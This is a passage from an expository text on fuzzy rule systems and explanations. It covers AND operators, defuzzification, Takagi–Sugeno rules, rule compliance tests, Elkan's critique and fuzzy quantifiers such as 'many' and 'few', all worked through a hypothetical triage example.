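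Cohen and colleagues report that the minimum does better on worst-case error and the product does better on average error. To measure worst-case error, they suppose that an expert's degrees a and b may each be off by up to δ, and look for the largest change this can cause in "a and b". That change is δ for the minimum, but it can reach 2δ − δ², nearly twice as much, for the product when both degrees are close to 1.

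For the average case, they assume that the errors in a and b are small, random and independent, each with variance σ². The variance of the result is then about σ² times the sum of the squares of its two slopes, which are the rates at which it changes with a and with b. The minimum has one slope of 1 and one of 0, so its variance is σ². The product has slopes b and a, so its variance is (a² + b²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3 over all values of a and b from 0 to 1. A typical error is therefore about 18% smaller with the product.

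The product's advantage over the minimum comes from rules that barely apply. For Rule 1, a² + b² is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the product does no better than the minimum. For Rule 2, which barely applies, the sum is only 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2.

For a doctor treating one patient, the main risk is a single large error, which favours the minimum. But the results of Cohen and colleagues concern a single AND and do not necessarily carry over to the final score. If the triage patient's degrees for "high" and "fast" are both 0.1 too high, correcting them lowers the score slightly more with the minimum (from 6.03 to 5.56) than with the product (from 6.02 to 5.61).

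The case for the minimum is stronger in an explanation because the program can then name the one condition that limits a rule, which it can't do with the product. Babuška also points out that the minimum ignores redundancy. If "the heart rate is fast" has degree 0.6, then "the heart rate is fast and the heart rate is fast" has degree 0.6 with the minimum but 0.36 with the product. The product would therefore weaken a rule for no good reason if the rule listed the same fact twice in different words.

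The choice of AND operation may hardly affect performance in practice. In *Applicability of the fuzzy operators in the design of fuzzy logic controllers*, Cordón, Herrera and Peregrin (1997) built controllers from many combinations of operations and tested them on two tasks, balancing a simulated pendulum with seven rules and reproducing the straight line Y = X with five. On the pendulum task, the average scores for five versions of AND ranged only from 0.488 to 0.507 on a scale from 0 to 1. The minimum scored lowest, but they considered the difference negligible.

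### Clipping, scaling and when to merge

Clipping flattens the top of a THEN set. Scaling the set instead, by multiplying each degree by the firing strength, preserves its shape. Scaling turns Rule 1's set into 0.06u, a straight line that rises to 0.6 at u = 10. The highest urgency then has the most support, whereas clipping gives equal support to every urgency from 6 to 10.

In tests by Cordón and colleagues, clipping averaged 0.90 over both tasks and scaling averaged 0.81. These were the highest scores among about forty operations, apart from one operation that scored close to scaling. Nearly all of the gap between clipping and scaling comes from the pendulum task, where a controller scored 0 if it lost control. No controller that used clipping lost control. Those that used scaling or a related operation did so mostly when they merged the rules by the minimum, which Mamdani inference never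 does. On the straight-line task, scaling scored 0.98 and clipping 0.97 when used with the maximum to merge the rules and the centre of gravity to compute the output. These results give little reason to avoid scaling in an ordinary Mamdani system.

Another method reduces each rule's output to a number, then averages the numbers, weighted by firing strength. In the triage example, the clipped set for "high" is flat from 6 to 10, so its middle is 8, and the clipped set for "low" is flat from 0 to 8, so its middle is 4. The weighted average is (0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 4)/0.8 = 7. This method had the best average score of those Cordón and colleagues tested, 0.62 against 0.38 for the centre of gravity, but those averages include many operations that are unsuited to control. With clipping on the straight line, the scores were closer, at 0.996 and 0.97.

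Averaging the rules' numbers makes the answer easier to explain, an advantage these tests did not measure. The program can report that Rule 1 had three quarters of the weight and Rule 2 one quarter. The centre of gravity of a merged curve is harder to divide between the rules, because their sets overlap and taking the maximum discards part of the overlap.

For the triage patient, the different choices give these scores:

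| AND | THEN sets | Reduction to a number | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Clipped | Centre of gravity | 6.03 |
| Product | Clipped | Centre of gravity | 6.02 |
| Minimum | Scaled | Centre of gravity | 6.22 |
| Product | Scaled | Centre of gravity | 6.52 |
| Minimum | Clipped | Weighted average of the rules' middles | 7.00 |
| Minimum | Clipped | Mean of maxima | 8.00 |

Every row uses the same patient, rules and curves for the words. If a hospital sent patients straight to a doctor at a score of 7, this patient would wait under the first four methods but not under the last two. An engineer can tune the rules until the chosen method gives sensible results, but a reader who sees only the sentences cannot tell which method was used.

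### Rules that end in a formula

In 1985 Takagi and Sugeno proposed rules with words in their IF parts and formulas in their THEN parts. A Takagi–Sugeno version of the triage rules might set the urgency to 4 + 2(t − 37) when the temperature t is high and the heart rate is fast, and to 1 + (t − 37) when both are normal. At 39 °C the formulas give 8 and 3. The output is the average of these values weighted by the rules' firing strengths, (0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 3)/0.8 = 6.75, so there is no fuzzy set to merge or defuzzify.

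Each Takagi–Sugeno rule is a linear model that holds in one region of the inputs, and the weights blend the models smoothly where regions overlap. The method appeals to engineers because they can extend tools for linear systems to it, including the stability tests that Mamdani's critics had found missing in 1976. Matía, Jiménez and colleagues (2002) concluded that Takagi–Sugeno models better represent how a system changes over time, though only near the points where the linear models were fitted, and that Mamdani models better represent its static features.

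The formulas are harder for a domain expert to judge than rules stated in words. A nurse can agree or disagree that a feverish patient with a fast heart rate is urgent, but her experience doesn't tell her whether the 2 in the formula should be 1.8. The blending makes such numbers even harder to judge, since the output usually combines several formulas.

A compromise is to use a single number as each rule's THEN part. Babuška calls this the singleton model, and it is both the simplest Takagi–Sugeno system and a special case of Mamdani's. With 10 for "high" urgency and 0 for "low", the patient scores 0.6 × 10/0.8 = 7.5, and scores can now cover the whole range from 0 to 10. Rules with the same conclusion also add up, so the two extra rules for breathing and blood pressure would raise the score to (3 × 0.6 × 10)/(3 × 0.6 + 0.2) = 9. That increase is justified only if the rules are independent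 reasons for urgency, and fever, fast breathing and a fast heart rate can all be signs of one infection.

### How the number of rules grows

The patient with a temperature of 40 °C and a normal heart rate got no score because the two rules leave gaps. Two words for each of two inputs allow four combinations, and the department wrote rules for two of them. In general, the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of words for all the inputs. With three words for each of n inputs it is 3ⁿ:

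| Inputs | Rules needed to cover every combination |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 |
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 |

A model that predicts illness or credit risk can easily have twenty inputs, which would require more rules than anyone could write or read.

Designers avoid most of this growth by not writing a rule for every combination of words. With three words for each of the steam engine's four inputs, a full set would have required 81 rules for each control. Assilian used only 24 rules in all, because many of them ignored some inputs and the words overlapped. Cordón and colleagues used only seven rules for their pendulum, which had 49 combinations of words. Short rules cover more cases and are easier to read. But someone has to know which inputs a rule can safely leave out, and that takes the kind of expertise Assilian gained at the controls.

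Splitting the rules into layers also reduces their number. With five words for each of three inputs, a single layer needs 125 rules. Babuška uses 25 rules to combine two of the inputs into an intermediate quantity and another 25 to combine that quantity with the third input, for a total of 50. A triage system could first work out "signs of infection" from temperature and white blood cells, and then the urgency from infection and heart rate. The program can pass degrees directly between layers, so if the first layer gives "infection is severe" a degree of 0.7, the second layer's rules use 0.7. A doctor may find this chain natural, since she also reasons through intermediate diagnoses. But Babuška warns that if nobody can measure the intermediate quantity, nobody can directly check whether its fuzzy sets are right.

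### What universal approximation promises

Babuška cites a 1992 result by Wang that fuzzy models can approximate any smooth function to any degree of accuracy. Izquierdo and Izquierdo likewise call Mamdani systems universal fuzzy controllers, following work by Cao and colleagues. Under such theorems, for any smooth relation between inputs and output over a limited range, and any error, however small, some set of fuzzy rules stays within that error across the whole range. A black-box model with a smooth output is such a relation, so in principle fuzzy rules can imitate it almost perfectly.

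The theorems do not limit how many rules this takes. Consider the function y = x² for x between 0 and 1, with evenly spaced triangular sets that overlap only with their neighbours and one rule for each word, each with a singleton output. The rules then produce straight lines between points on the curve. If the points are spaced h apart in x, the largest error is h²/4. Keeping the error within 0.01 takes six words, and keeping it within 0.0001 takes 51. Adding a second input with 51 words would raise the total to 2,601 rules.

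No language has 51 distinguishable words for the steps between "low" and "high". Babuška suggests using at most about nine fuzzy sets per variable so that they keep a linguistic meaning. A system with more sets may still be accurate, but its rules become a table of numbers with labels attached. A short list of readable rules therefore often can't match a complicated model closely, even though the theorem guarantees that a close match is always possible with enough rules.

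The theorems also do not show how to find the rules, either from an expert or from data. They do not distinguish fuzzy rules from the models those rules are supposed to explain, since Babuška places the singleton model in the same general class of function approximators as neural networks.

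## What the rules guarantee and what they do not

A set of fuzzy rules can approximate a model closely and still produce outputs that contradict its individual rules. The approximation theorems apply to the combined output of all the rules, but a doctor usually sees one or two rules next to a score. If the patient fits the IF part of a rule, the doctor will expect the score to fit the THEN part.

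### A test for a rule

Izquierdo and Izquierdo turned this expectation into a test. For the rule "if X is A, then Y is B", let A(x) be the degree to which the input x belongs to A, let y(x) be the number that the system returns, and let B(y(x)) be the degree to which that number belongs to B. The system complies with the rule if

B(y(x)) ≥ A(x) for every input x.

The output must belong to B at least as much as the input belongs to A. When all membership degrees are 0 or 1, this is the ordinary meaning of "if". An input that fits A requires an output that fits B, and any other input allows any output.

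The system narrowly passes the test for the triage patient with a temperature of 39 °C and a heart rate of 110, because Rule 1 fires at 0.6 and the score of 6.03 is "high" to degree 0.603. It fails for a patient at 39.5 °C with a heart rate of 130, who satisfies the IF part fully but scores 6.67, which is "high" only to degree 0.67.

Izquierdo and Izquierdo found the same problem with the rule "if X is large, then Y is large", where both quantities run from 0 to 10 and a value z is "large" to degree z/10. A system could satisfy this rule by always returning 10, or by returning x. The Mamdani output is (5 − x²/60)/(1 − x/20), which rises only from 5 to 6.67 as x goes from 0 to 10. For every x above about 6.3, the output is less than x and fails the test.

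### Two counterexamples

A Mamdani system can return an output that completely violates its own rule. In the rule "if X is large, then Y is not about five", the set "about five" is symmetric around 5, so "not about five" is symmetric too, with degree 0 at 5. Clipping preserves this symmetry, and the centre of gravity of a symmetric shape is at its middle, so the system returns exactly 5 whenever the rule fires. At x = 10, the input satisfies the IF part to degree 1, but the output satisfies the THEN part to degree 0. For the same reason, a robot with the rule "if there is a tree ahead, do not steer straight" would steer straight and hit the tree.

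The cause is defuzzification. Before this last step, the clipped set correctly gives 5, and only 5, a degree of 0. But the set's centre of gravity is 5, and so is its mean of maxima. Taking the lowest or the highest of the best-supported values would avoid the problem. Izquierdo and Izquierdo note that with a single rule these two methods always pass the test if some output fully belongs to B. But their outputs can jump, like those of the mean of maxima.

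The second counterexample has two rules:

- If X is approximately less than three, then Y is greater than five.
- If X is approximately less than two, then Y is about nine.

An input of 1 fully satisfies both IF parts, so the only output that fully satisfies both rules is 9, but the Mamdani system returns 7.47. "Greater than five" rises from 0 at 4 to 1 at 6 and stays at 1 up to 10, and "about nine" is a narrow peak inside it. The system takes the larger degree at every point, which leaves "greater than five" unchanged, and then returns the balance point of that shape.

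The system loses the narrow peak at 9 when it merges the two sets by taking their maximum. Taking their minimum would have kept the peak and returned 9. Changing only the defuzzification method does not help here, because the lowest of the best-supported values is 6 and the highest is 10, and both belong to "about nine" to degree 0.

A rule added to refine a system can easily fire without changing the output. Suppose a hospital has a general rule that feverish patients have an urgency above five, and adds a rule that feverish patients with weak immune systems have an urgency of about nine. For a patient who fits both rules fully, the program can correctly report that the new rule fired at full strength, even though the score is the same as before.

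### Rules as examples and rules as constraints

Logicians trace these failures to a misreading of what a Mamdani rule is. Izquierdo and Izquierdo quote Klawonn and Novák (1996), who wrote that the procedure "is not a logical inference", and Hájek (1998), who complained that books on fuzzy control present the rules as implications and then build something that has little to do with implication. Dubois and Prade (1996), in *What are fuzzy rules and how to use them*, explain that a rule's interpretation determines how to combine it with others. Merging rules by the maximum is correct when they describe alternative cases, but not when they must all hold at once.

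Ughetto, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Implicative and conjunctive fuzzy rules*, describe two interpretations of a fuzzy rule. It can be an example that shows which outputs have gone with which inputs, or a constraint that forbids some outputs.

| | Mamdani rules (examples) | Implication-based rules (constraints) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Maximum | Minimum |
| A rule that does not apply | Supports no output | Allows every output |
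| An output with degree 0 | No rule supports it | Some rule forbids it |
| An output with degree 1 | Some rule fully supports it | No rule counts against it |
| Effect of adding a rule | Can only add support | Can only remove possibilities |

Izquierdo and Izquierdo demonstrate the difference with the rule "if X is an outlier, then Y is very small or very large". Splitting it into one rule for "very small" and another for "very large" does not change the output of a Mamdani system, but the two rules would contradict each other if they were read as constraints.

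Assilian's rules for the steam engine were examples of what he would have done in each region of states. A doctor is more likely to read a rule as a constraint. Dubois and Prade, whom Izquierdo and Izquierdo quote, found it surprising that fuzzy control relied on example rules, because that is not what "rule" usually means in expert systems.

Implication-based rules comply with the second reading. The strictest version turns the test itself into the method, so that a rule allows an output y only if B(y) ≥ A(x). For the triage patient, Rule 1 then requires an urgency that is "high" to at least 0.6, which means 6 or more. Rule 2 requires one that is "low" to at least 0.2, which means 8 or less. The urgency must lie between 6 and 8. For other patients, the same rules give these results:

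| Temperature and heart rate | Rules 1 and 2 fire at | Mamdani score | Urgency allowed by the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 °C, 110 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 6.03 | 6 to 8 |
| 39.5 °C, 130 | 1 and 0 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 38.25 °C, 105 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 39.25 °C, 85 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 5 | 1 to 9 |
| 40 °C, 80 | 0 and 0 | none | 0 to 10 |

The constraints give different ranges for the two patients whom the Mamdani score does not distinguish. For the patient with a high fever and an almost normal heart rate, the wide range shows that the rules hardly apply. When no rule applies, the result is the whole scale, which correctly shows that the rules provide no information about the patient.

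Ughetto and colleagues call such rules gradual, as in "the redder the tomato, the riper it is". They contrast gradual rules with certainty rules, such as "if a vegetable is big and orange, it is a pumpkin". If the vegetable is only fairly big, the conclusion becomes less certain, but the vegetable does not become less of a pumpkin. A certainty rule that fires at 0.6 therefore leaves every output possible to a degree of at least 0.4. The triage rules could be of either type. A higher temperature might mean greater urgency, or it might only make urgency more certain, and whoever writes the rules has to decide which.

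The first drawback of constraints is that they can conflict. Suppose the department adds the rule "if the breathing is normal, then the urgency is low", and the triage patient's breathing is fully normal. The new rule allows only an urgency of 0, while Rule 1 requires at least 6, so no urgency is acceptable. For the same patient, the Mamdani system returns 4.56, which violates both rules, and gives no warning. A controller has to produce an answer every few seconds and can't stop at a conflict, but a doctor would want to know about it. Dubois and Prade write that research on fuzzy control neglected checks for such conflicts, although these checks seem important for validating a system.

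Another drawback is that constraints often leave a range of values, so anyone who wants a single score still has to choose one. Izquierdo and Izquierdo compare this to a detective who learns that the culprit was a dog and arrests the first dog he sees. The choice is consistent with the evidence but does not follow from it. Constraints also require more computation when the inputs are fuzzy. Mamdani rules can be handled separately because the order of two maxima can be swapped, but constraints involve a maximum and a minimum, whose order generally cannot be.

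### Elkan's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Charles Elkan criticized fuzzy logic as a whole in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1993). He argued that if logically equivalent statements must have equal degrees of truth, fuzzy logic's operations allow only two degrees. The magazine *IEEE Expert* published a revised version under the same title in 1994, along with about fifteen replies.

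The argument compares two ways of writing "if A, then B" that are equivalent in ordinary logic. Suppose "the heart rate is fast" is true to degree 0.2 and "the urgency is high" is true to degree 0.4.

| Statement | Calculation | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| It is not true that the heart rate is fast and the urgency is not high | 1 − min(0.2, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| The urgency is high, or the heart rate is not fast and the urgency is not high | max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.6)) | 0.6 |

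Elkan proved that if statements that are equivalent in classical logic must always have the same degree of truth, then any two statements have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1. Only one degree and its complement could then be used from the whole scale of 0 to 1.

Most of the replies rejected the requirement rather than the proof. Zadeh's reply showed that the second statement follows from the first only if the law of excluded middle holds, meaning that "B or not B" is always fully true. Fuzzy logic omits this law by design, because a pressure of 144 is neither fully high nor fully not high. The theorem is therefore not evidence that fuzzy logic is inconsistent. *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (Trillas and Alsina, 2001) later showed that other definitions of AND, OR and NOT can preserve the disputed equivalence, but they break De Morgan's laws, such as the one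 that equates "not (A and B)" with "not A or not B".

Elkan answered that anyone who rejects the excluded middle must also reject many equivalences that don't resemble it, and that engineers might use one of these by accident when they simplify a set of rules. His warning also applies to writing explanations, because a program that uses an equivalence from ordinary logic to put a rule in plainer words can change the rule's degree from 0.8 to 0.6 without anyone noticing.

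In the rest of the paper, Elkan asked why fuzzy logic had succeeded in practice. He searched databases of more than 1.3 million publications and found no report of an expert system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Nearly all the successful applications were controllers, which typically had fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20, and no rule used another rule's conclusion. Engineers or learning algorithms tuned the numbers in each controller until it worked. Elkan attributed the success to these features and thought other numerical rules would have worked equally well. Zadeh named counterexamples, including the medical system CADIAG-2, but Elkan replied that the papers on it reported only clinical trials.

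In his reply to Elkan, Mamdani denied that there was any paradox, because a successful application cannot prove that the theory behind it is right. He thought fuzzy control worked because an engineer could shape the controller's response in one region without disturbing distant ones, and the fuzzy sets joined the regions smoothly. He added that practical fixes such as defuzzification often "sit uncomfortably in the original theory". Zadeh wrote that fuzzy logic in the narrow sense of a logical system plays a very minor role in control, and described control rules as a union of cases. On the question that matters for explanations, Elkan, Mamdani and Zadeh largely agreed that the record of fuzzy controllers is not evidence that their rules are sound reasoning.

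Elkan also gave the example of a watermelon, which is by definition red inside and green outside. If the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8, the minimum gives 0.5. Elkan thought the result should be higher because the two signs reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets objected that these are degrees of uncertainty, not of truth, and that even the probability of two things together can never exceed the probability of either one. They were right about a definition, which requires both conditions. But a fever and a fast heart rate are usually separate signs of an illness, and Elkan's intuition is correct in that case. Whether the minimum suits an explanation therefore depends on whether its conditions are requirements or signs. In response to Elkan's example, the computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed an operation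 that raises the result when both degrees are above a neutral value and lowers it when both are below.

### What makes a rule base readable

Even rules that passed every logical test might be hard to understand. One standard for interpretability, which Silva and colleagues take from Lipton, is that every part of a model, including each input, parameter and calculation, should have its own intuitive explanation. Mamdani rules do not fully meet this standard, even though each one is a sentence. Izquierdo and Izquierdo show that nobody can work out a rule's effect on the output without knowing which other rules fire with it.

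Designers mostly try to keep rules readable by restricting the words and the number of rules. A common restriction on the words is to require a strong fuzzy partition. This means that the degrees of all the words for a quantity add up to 1 at every value, and normally no more than two neighbouring words overlap. The triage words meet this condition, so a temperature that is "high" to degree 0.8 is "normal" to degree 0.2. Assilian's words do not meet it, because his degrees for an error of +4 add up to 1.5.

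A strong partition ensures that every value fits some word to a degree of at least 0.5, and that no value is fully "normal" and fully "high" at once. A small rule base lets a person read all the rules and follow them by hand. Both properties are useful, but neither guarantees that the output complies with the rules. The triage system has strong partitions for all three quantities and only two rules, yet it fails the test for the patient who fits Rule 1 perfectly.

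Replacing the output sets with single numbers, 10 for "high" and 0 for "low", fixes this fault. If the rules fire at r₁ and r₂, the score is 10r₁/(r₁ + r₂), which is "high" to degree r₁/(r₁ + r₂). Because the words form strong partitions, r₁ and r₂ add up to at most 1, so this degree is at least r₁. The same argument works for "low", so the system now passes the test for every patient to whom a rule applies.

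Adding rules can break this guarantee, even for rules that nobody changed. The two extra rules for breathing and blood pressure, both firing at 0.6, raised the triage patient's score to 9. That score is "low" only to degree 0.1, while Rule 2 fires at 0.2, so the system fails the test for Rule 2. Adding a word can also break the guarantee. Suppose the department introduces "medium", with its peak at 5, and moves "low" and "high" so that both reach 0 there. A patient for whom both rules fire at 0.5 still scores 5, which is now fully "medium" and neither "low" nor "high", although no rule mentions "medium".

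A strong partition also does not ensure that the words mean what the reader thinks they mean. Rescaling an output, which made a big difference at the sinter plant, moves the curves for all its words together, so a strong partition remains a strong partition.

### What a reader can conclude from a rule

Izquierdo and Izquierdo show that two natural inferences from a rule are unsafe in a Mamdani system. A doctor who reads "if the temperature is high and the heart rate is fast, then the urgency is high" might infer that the system rated a patient who clearly fits the IF part as very urgent. She might also infer from a middling score that the patient does not really fit the rule. With the original triage rules, a doctor who sees a score of 6.67 may conclude that the fever or the heart rate was unremarkable, when both were as extreme as the rules can represent.

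A program could guard against this by running the test for each patient and displaying both degrees, for example that the patient fits the rule fully but the score is "high" only to degree 0.67. It could also word the rules as examples. "This patient resembles those whom the department treats as urgent" describes a Mamdani rule more accurately than an if-then sentence does, and it allows for another rule that supports the opposite conclusion.

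The problem is harder to notice in a surrogate model, because fidelity measures only whether the outputs agree. Izquierdo and Izquierdo consider Mamdani systems safe for reproducing a known relation between inputs and outputs, which is what a surrogate does. But suppose a black box returns 5 for every input above 0. A surrogate with the single rule "if X is large, then Y is not about five" has a fidelity of 100%, yet the rule gives the user a false description of the output for every large input.

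## "Many" and "few" as membership functions

Mamdani inference does not count the rules that agree, so a sentence such as "many patients are feverish" needs a separate method, one that defines "many" and can count patients who are feverish only to some degree. Zadeh's *A computational approach to fuzzy quantifiers in natural languages* (1983) supplied both by treating words such as "many" and "few" as fuzzy sets of numbers. Yager's *A new approach to the summarization of data* (1982) had already proposed using such words to describe a table of data in sentences, each with its own degree of truth.

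### Counting patients who are partly feverish

Logicians call words of amount quantifiers, and Zadeh divided them into two kinds. An absolute quantifier, such as "about five", is a fuzzy set of counts. Díaz-Hermida and Vidal (2018), in *Fuzzy quantification for linguistic data analysis and data mining*, give "about five" a function that rises from 0 at two to 1 at four, stays at 1 up to six and falls back to 0 at eight. A relative quantifier, such as "most", is a fuzzy set of proportions between 0 and 1. Their function for "at least about 80%" rises from 0 at a proportion of 0.5 to 1 at 0.8, and a proportion of 0.7 fits it to degree 0.78.

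To count the members of a fuzzy set A, Zadeh adds up their degrees, and he calls the total the sigma-count. Dividing it by the number of things n gives a proportion p. The sentence "Q of the x are A" is true to the degree that p fits the quantifier Q:

truth = Q(p), where p = (A(x₁) + A(x₂) + … + A(xₙ))/n.

Two simple functions for "many" and "few" are enough for the examples from here on:

- many(p) is 0 up to p = 0.2, rises as (p − 0.2)/0.4, and is 1 from p = 0.6 upwards.
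- few(p) is 1 up to p = 0.1, falls as (0.5 − p)/0.4, and is 0 from p = 0.5 upwards.

These cut-offs are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Suppose five patients are feverish to degrees 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The sigma-count is 2.7, so p = 2.7/5 = 0.54. "Many patients are feverish" is therefore true to degree (0.54 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.85, and "few patients are feverish" is true to degree 0.

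Other cut-offs can reverse the answer. In *Linguistic Summaries as Explanation Mechanism for Classification Problems*, Wrede, Winands and Wilbik (2022) define "many" so that its membership rises from 0 at 0.6 to 1 at 0.65. By this definition, "many patients are feverish" is completely false for the same five patients, while "at least half of the patients are feverish" is true to degree 0.8. They chose the values for their six quantifiers to space the words evenly.

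### Sentences about part of a group

"Many of the old patients are feverish" is about only some of the patients, and age is a matter of degree too. For "Q of the x that are R are A", Zadeh replaces p with the share of R that also belongs to A:

truth = Q(sum of min(R(xᵢ), A(xᵢ)) / sum of R(xᵢ)).

With invented ages for the five patients, the calculation looks like this:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 | Sum |
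|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Old | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Old and feverish | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The proportion is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so "many of the old patients are feverish" is fully true. "Many of the feverish patients are old" has the same numerator but a larger denominator, so its proportion is 1.2/2.7 = 0.44 and it is true only to degree 0.61. In *A Computational Theory of Dispositions*, Zadeh shows how easy this difference is to miss in ordinary language. A man who likes most young women may not like mostly young women, because the first is a proportion of all young women and the second is a proportion of the women he likes.

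The formula does not measure the size of the subgroup. If every patient were old to degree 0.1 and feverish to degree 0.1, the proportion would be 1, and "Many of the old patients are feverish" would be fully true even though hardly anyone on the ward is old or feverish.

Zadeh thought that much of common knowledge has this form, with the quantifier left out. For example, "overeating causes obesity" can be short for "most of those who overeat are obese". He also showed how such statements combine. If most students are undergraduates and most undergraduates are young, then at least "most times most" of the students are young, where "most times most" is the product of the two fuzzy proportions. This conclusion is weaker than either premise. Similarly, if many patients on a ward are old and many of the old patients are feverish, then at least "many times many" of the patients are feverish. The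 membership function for this product rises from 0 at a proportion of 0.04 to 1 at 0.36. But a proportion of 0.36 is "many" only to degree 0.4, so a program that concluded "many patients are feverish" would overstate the proportion.

Yager's sentences, now known as linguistic summaries, use both formulas. A summary such as "most cars are fast" combines a quantifier with a property (the summarizer) and has a degree of truth. A longer version adds a qualifier to pick out a subgroup, as in "most new cars are fast". Wrede and colleagues used the longer version to explain a single classification. They trained a decision tree to recognise species of iris, put the measurements of one flower into words, and reported how the flowers that fit those words were classified. For a flower with wide petals, one summary was "almost all flowers with long petal width are Iris Virginica", with a truth of 0.73.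 The same summary with "most" instead of "almost all" had a truth of 1.

Their cut-offs imply that the proportion behind both sentences is about 94%. "Many", "at least half" and "quite some" would also be fully true of that proportion, since each has a lower cut-off than the one before. A program that picks the truest sentence will therefore tend to pick a weak one, and a reader told "quite some" is unlikely to guess 94%. The program also needs a rule that prefers the strongest quantifier that is still true enough.

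### "Few", "not many" and "many are not"

A program can express that a proportion p is not large in three ways, which people easily confuse. It can use "few", which has its own membership function. It can negate the whole sentence, so that "not many are feverish" has the degree 1 − many(p). Or it can negate the property, so that "many are not feverish" has the degree many(1 − p), the mirror image of "many".

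| Proportion feverish | Many | Few | Not many | Many are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If 30% of the patients are feverish, "few are feverish" is true to degree 0.5, "not many are feverish" to degree 0.75, and "many are not feverish" to degree 1. At 50%, "many are feverish" and "many are not feverish" are both true to degree 0.75. This is reasonable because a group can contain many of each. Likewise, when a sentence reports evidence for and against a decision, "many factors oppose it" does not mean that few factors support it.

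The table also shows a gap between the two words. At a proportion of 0.35, "many" and "few" are each true only to degree 0.375, so a program limited to these two words must either produce a mostly false statement or produce none. Adding a third word that peaks in the gap, such as "some", would solve this.

### Ten patients with half a fever

Suppose ten patients are each feverish to degree 0.5. The sigma-count is 5 and p is 0.5, so "many patients are feverish" is true to degree 0.75. The result is the same if five patients have a full fever and five have none, although a doctor would treat the two groups differently. Diaz-Hermida, Pereira-Fariña and colleagues (2016) describe a more extreme case in *Characterizing Quantifier Fuzzification Mechanisms*. A hundred people who are each tall to degree 0.01 have a sigma-count of 1, so they make "there is a tall person" as true as one fully tall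 person would.

Zadeh knew that many low degrees could add up to the same total as a few high ones, and suggested leaving out degrees below some threshold. That removes the hundred people at 0.01, but it cannot separate the two wards. At a threshold of 0.4, all ten patients at 0.5 still count and "many" stays at 0.75, while at 0.6 none of them counts and "many" drops to 0.

Yager's later method, the ordered weighted average (OWA), distinguishes the two cases. It sorts the n degrees from highest to lowest and gives the k-th degree the weight Q(k/n) − Q((k − 1)/n), which is the quantifier's increase when the number of full members goes from k − 1 to k. For ten patients and "many", the third to sixth degrees each have a weight of 0.25 and the others have none. Ten patients at 0.5 then give 0.5. With five patients at 1 and five at 0, the third, fourth and fifth degrees are 1 and the sixth is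 0, which gives 0.75.

The difference between the OWA and the sigma-count is easier to see if a degree is read as the share of doctors who would call the patient feverish. When all ten patients are feverish to degree 0.5, the lenient half of the doctors see ten feverish patients and the strict half see none, so half of the doctors agree that many patients are feverish. When five patients have a full fever and the other five have none, every doctor sees five. The OWA is the average truth of "many patients are feverish" over all the doctors, whereas the sigma-count first averages the number of feverish patients they see and then applies "many" to that average.

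The OWA works only for quantifiers that rise from 0 to 1, so it cannot evaluate "few" directly. The GD method, named after the computer scientist Delgado, removes this restriction. Cascallar-Fuentes, Ramos-Soto and Bugarín-Diz, in *An Experimental Study on the Behaviour of Fuzzy Quantification Models*, give its formula as the sum over k from 0 to n of

(bₖ − bₖ₊₁) × Q(k/n),

with b₀ = 1 and bₙ₊₁ = 0. Each difference bₖ − bₖ₊₁ is the share of doctors who see exactly k feverish patients. For rising quantifiers the result equals the OWA. For the ten patients at 0.5, GD gives "few" a truth of 0.5, the same as "many", because half of the doctors see no fever at all.

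This ward is unusual because all ten patients have a mild fever, but a reader can't learn that from any value for "many". The program needs another word for the property, such as "slightly feverish", which would fit every patient well.

### Generalized quantifiers and fuzzification

Linguists and logicians analyse such words with the theory of generalized quantifiers, which Barwise and Cooper set out in 1981. It treats a quantifier as a relation between sets. "All A are B" means that A is contained in B, and "at least 80% of A are B" means that at least 80% of A's members are also in B. Glöckner and Knoll, in *Fuzzy Quantifiers for Data Summarization and their Role in Granular Computing*, point out that the theory recognises more than thirty types of quantifier, of which Zadeh's two kinds are only the basic ones. It also covers comparisons such as "more A's than B's are C's", which are neither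 absolute nor relative in Zadeh's sense. But its sets have sharp boundaries, so it cannot handle patients who are feverish to degree 0.5.

Glöckner combined the two approaches in two steps. First, an author defines the quantifier for ordinary sets, where counting is easy, but lets the result be a degree. The function many(p) is such a definition if p is an ordinary proportion. Then a general procedure, called a quantifier fuzzification mechanism, extends the definition to fuzzy sets by determining how to treat partial members.

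Glöckner and Knoll require a mechanism to satisfy six axioms. For example, it must agree with the original definition whenever the sets are ordinary, and it must make "all X's are Y's" exactly as true as "it is not the case that some X's are not Y's". Such requirements suit explanations because a program may choose either wording, and readers will assume that both mean the same.

Diaz-Hermida and colleagues compared six mechanisms, including some of Glöckner's. One of them, called F^MD, extends GD. Another, F^A, treats each degree as an independent probability that the patient is feverish, and averages the truth of the sentence over every possible set of feverish patients. Glöckner and Knoll prefer M_CX, which for a rising quantifier takes the largest value of min(Q(k/n), bₖ) over all k. For "many patients are feverish", the methods give these results:

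| Method | Ten patients at 0.5 | Five at 1 and five at 0 | Five at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-count | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| OWA, GD and F^MD | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F^A | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
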